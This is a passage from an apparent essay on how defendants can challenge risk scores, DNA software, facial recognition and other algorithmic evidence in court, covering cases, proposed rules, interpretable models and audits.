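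These warnings are a kind of explanation. They frankly describe the tool's general weaknesses to the judge, but they give the defendant nothing he can use to challenge his own score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate some people's risk still cannot tell whether it has overestimated the defendant's.

The case of Glenn Rodríguez suggests that checking the answers entered into a risk-assessment tool is not enough to challenge its score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described how a New York parole board denied him parole after COMPAS rated him high-risk. Rodríguez found that an official had answered one question about him wrongly, but he could not show how much the mistake had mattered without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers.

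A European borrower in his position would now have a better argument. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing around €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that her GDPR right to meaningful information about the logic involved required the company that made the assessment to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh the company's interest against hers.

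With that kind of answer, Rodríguez would have known whether he was denied parole because of the wrong entry. However, the ruling concerns credit scoring under the GDPR, and the directive for police data lacks the phrase the ruling is based on. The ruling's approach to trade secrets would be easier to apply in criminal cases, since a criminal court can also look at a document in private and decide what the defence may see.

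A counterfactual explanation also leaves some errors hidden. Suppose a tool wrongly gives everyone under 25 too low a score. The company can truthfully tell a 23-year-old that he would have passed at 26. He will then know why he failed, but not that the rule is mistaken. To find that out, he would need results for many people his age.

### When the software is the witness

New Jersey's courts have gone further than most in giving defendants such material. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's supreme court reviewed a breath-testing device used on drivers. Before the court ruled, outside experts examined the device's source code and found an error that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third sample. The court still accepted the device, subject to conditions.

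*State v. Pickett* (2021) applied this experience to DNA. Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that interprets samples containing several people's DNA. Such programs report a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂),

where *E* is the pattern found in the sample, *H*₁ is the claim that the suspect contributed to it and *H*₂ the claim that an unrelated person did instead. A ratio of one million means that the pattern is a million times more probable under the first claim. It does not mean that the odds of guilt are a million to one, and it depends on assumptions about how DNA degrades and how many people contributed. No juror could recalculate it.

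The company had offered the defence expert a supervised look, on strict terms, at about 170,000 lines of code. The appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which lets the expert study the code but forbids her to share it. It told trial judges to consider how well the defence had justified its request, how specific the request was and how to protect the company's property. A protective order deals with most of the trade-secrecy objection, at least where the defence can pay someone to read the code.

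Two programs can also produce different results from the same evidence. In a 2016 murder trial in upstate New York, TrueAllele's DNA result was inconclusive, while the result from its competitor STRmix supported a link to the defendant, Oral Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory had not done its own validation, and Hillary was acquitted. Freiesleben and colleagues thought conflicting predictions were one of three kinds of evidence a person could use, but an explanation of either program's result would not have revealed the conflict.

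*State v. Arteaga* (2023) concerned facial recognition after an armed robbery. New Jersey investigators found no match for a still from the security camera, so they asked the New York police, who identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. The appeals court ordered the prosecution to give the defence what it had requested, including the software's name, its error rates, the database, any edits to the picture and the other candidates.

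A hypothetical example shows why the other candidates matter. Suppose software compares the still with a million photographs and wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in 100,000. Each search will return about ten innocent people. If the robber is in the database half the time, and the software finds him in 90% of those searches, the average search returns 0.45 correct names. Only about 4% of the names returned would be right (0.45 out of 10.45). The top-ranked name is more likely to be right than the others, but nobody can judge how much more likely without seeing the scores.

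The witnesses do not remove the doubt. The software selects people who look like the robber, so a witness is more likely to misidentify an innocent man on its list than a random person. A feature-attribution map could show the officer that the match was based on the eyes and jaw, which might help her compare the pictures. But the defence would not learn from it that the man ranked second lived across the street from the shop.

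### The Cybercheck reports

The disputes over Cybercheck, a Canadian product, show that a report can reach a jury without the data another expert would need to repeat the analysis. Prosecutors in several US murder cases used Cybercheck reports to place a suspect, or his phone, near the scene. The reports gave a location, a time and an accuracy percentage. The company attributed the findings to machine learning and publicly available data.

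NBC News reported in 2024 on a murder case in Akron, Ohio, in which one report placed the suspect at the scene on the wrong date, more than two weeks after the killing. A second report corrected the date and was otherwise the same. An investigator who read only the second report would have found it precise and convincing. The defence lawyer had grounds to question it because he had both.

When lawyers asked how the reports were produced, judges often excluded them or prosecutors withdrew them. An Ohio judge excluded one after the company's founder refused to disclose how the software worked, and a New York judge excluded another because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable. But some defendants had already been convicted in trials where jurors heard such evidence, and people who pleaded guilty after reading a report may never have challenged it.

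The proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published for comment in August 2025, addresses part of this problem. A party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the standard for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Prosecutors would carry this burden when they offer such output. If a report only led detectives to a suspect, the rule would do little for that suspect, because the prosecutor could leave the report out of the trial and rely on the evidence police found afterwards.

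### Challenging the tool instead of the output

People can sometimes challenge a tool in court without having received any output from it. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to automatically analyse large amounts of stored data. Hesse was already using a platform built on software from the US company Palantir, but the complainants didn't have to show that the platform had flagged them. The court held that the laws allowed serious intrusions on privacy without setting a high enough threshold, and that lawmakers must limit the data and methods used. It struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's continue, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

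Nobody received an explanation of a search result, but the ruling protected people who might never learn that the police had searched for them. A right to request an explanation cannot protect such people.

The Court of Appeal of England and Wales reached a similar result in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), on live facial recognition. The force had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer, for commercial reasons, would not reveal details of its training data. The court understood the manufacturer's position but held that the force was still responsible for finding out whether the software was biased. The police therefore bore the consequences of secrecy, which in *Loomis* had fallen on the defendant. This seems much better, since the police, unlike a defendant, can refuse to buy a product.

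### What the defence needs

An explanation designed for an officer, like the colours on the linkage screen, helps her choose what to do next. A defence lawyer, by contrast, starts with a claim already made against her client.

| Question for the court | What an explanation on the officer's screen offers | What would let the defence test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts about this person right? | The facts that counted most | All the inputs, and who entered them |
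| Would the tool give the same result again? | Usually nothing | Logs, settings and the software version |
| How often is it wrong in cases like this? | At best a confidence score | Error rates from tests under similar conditions |
| Did it point to anyone else? | Reasons for the result shown | The full list of candidates with their scores |
| Does the program do what its maker says? | The intended method | Source code, or access for an independent tester |

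Some cases don't need everything in the right-hand column. If the police can prove a link from fingerprints and a confession, the ranking that first brought the two files together hardly matters at trial. The ranking matters a great deal if an analyst will testify that the tool supports the link, or if the police say the ranking was their reason for searching a flat.

Of the items on the list, logs cost the least to keep and are perhaps the easiest to lose. A 2025 California law requires police officers to disclose when they used AI to draft a report, and requires their agencies to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer can compare that draft with the signed report and see what the officer changed. Without the draft, the lawyer would have only the signed report, and the officer might no longer remember which sentences he wrote.

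### Should courts accept only interpretable models?

Courts could avoid much of this trouble by using interpretable models, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett think the government should have to justify any use of a black-box model that affects a criminal defendant's rights.

They reject the idea that secrecy or complexity buys accuracy. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules, learned from data on defendants in Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years if a person is

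- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Suppose it flags a man of 22 with two prior offences, and his lawyer discovers that one of them was committed by someone else with the same name. With one prior offence, none of the rules applies to him and the prediction changes. She can prove this in a minute, without an expert or a court order. Rodríguez could have done the same if he had been assessed with a list like this.

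Any reader can also see that the list treats young men more harshly than young women, and can ask whether the law allows that. But a rule can be visible and still be unjustified. If a judge detained a 19-year-old because he was 19 and male, that explanation would be faithful, but it would be a poor legal reason. Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is also not a demanding standard, since both are wrong about roughly one person in three.

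Defenders of complex models reply that validation matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. By the same reasoning, a court could accept DNA software that had analysed thousands of known mixtures with very few errors, even if no one could follow each calculation.

This is a good argument where the tests exist and resemble the case. Often they don't. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology considered such DNA programs established for mixtures of up to three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. A result from a four-person mixture on a door handle would be outside that range, however good the record inside it. Small tests also promise less than they seem to. If a program makes no errors in 300 trials, its true error rate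 could still be 1%, because a program that bad would pass all 300 about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Validation and code review also catch different faults. In a 2016 federal case, a defence expert examined the source code of New York City's own DNA program and found that it dropped some data from its calculations, which its users might not have noticed. A test of average accuracy can miss a fault that affects only a few samples. If a model works as written but predicts badly, a reviewer may not discover this by reading the code.

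The objection about police methods is strongest for tools that look for deception. A fraudster who knew that the web-shop checker looked up tax numbers could obtain a valid one. The objection is weak for reoffending scores, because people cannot change their age or past convictions to improve their score. Even for the web-shop checker, a judge can give access only to the defence and its expert, as the New Jersey court did. Some details could still leak, and a police force may reasonably drop a minor charge to avoid that risk.

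People are opaque too, but that is a better argument for giving the defence access to an AI tool than for leaving the tool opaque. A detective who stops a man on a hunch may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with it. Rotolo and Sartor accept that judges' written reasons, too, need not describe how they reached the result. But a detective can be cross-examined, and the defence lawyer can ask what she would have done if the man had been older. Changing the age in a program and running it again would answer that question far more reliably than she can, but the defence can do this only if it has access to the program.

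On the whole, Rudin and Garrett have the stronger case for reoffending scores and similar tools that use a few recorded facts. Crime linkage with five features probably belongs in the same group. Facial recognition does not, because no short list of rules can compare faces well. Banning black boxes there would effectively ban the technology, which some people would welcome. For courts that admit facial recognition evidence, error rates and the list of candidates are more useful than any account of which pixels mattered.

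### What audits have found

Auditors can look at many cases at once, including those that never reach a court. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, including the police's Crime Anticipation System. Six fell short of the auditors' basic requirements. The police system was one of them, partly because the police did not check it for bias. Such bias appears only when someone compares predictions across neighbourhoods, so a clearer explanation for intelligence officers would not have revealed it.

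Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex came closer to auditing the human check in their independent 2019 report on six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. The software produced 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 as not credible, and officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they checked, eight were the right person and 14, nearly two in three, were not. Some officers had set off before the operators finished comparing the pictures.

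Police officers can leave even less of a record. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 US police departments had arrested people after facial recognition matches without other evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after such a match. Under the city's 2024 settlement with him, they may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a witness's choice from a photo line-up that directly followed one. They must first find independent evidence, which gives the defence something to check.

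None of these inquiries measured how often officers recorded the reasons an AI tool gave them, or whether those reasons affected what they did. The Law Enforcement Directive requires police systems to log who consulted personal data, when and for what purpose. Such a log could show that an analyst opened a file at 10.15 to investigate a robbery, but not whether a dark blue cell had persuaded her that two crimes were linked. A lawyer who asked her about it two years later would have to rely on her memory.
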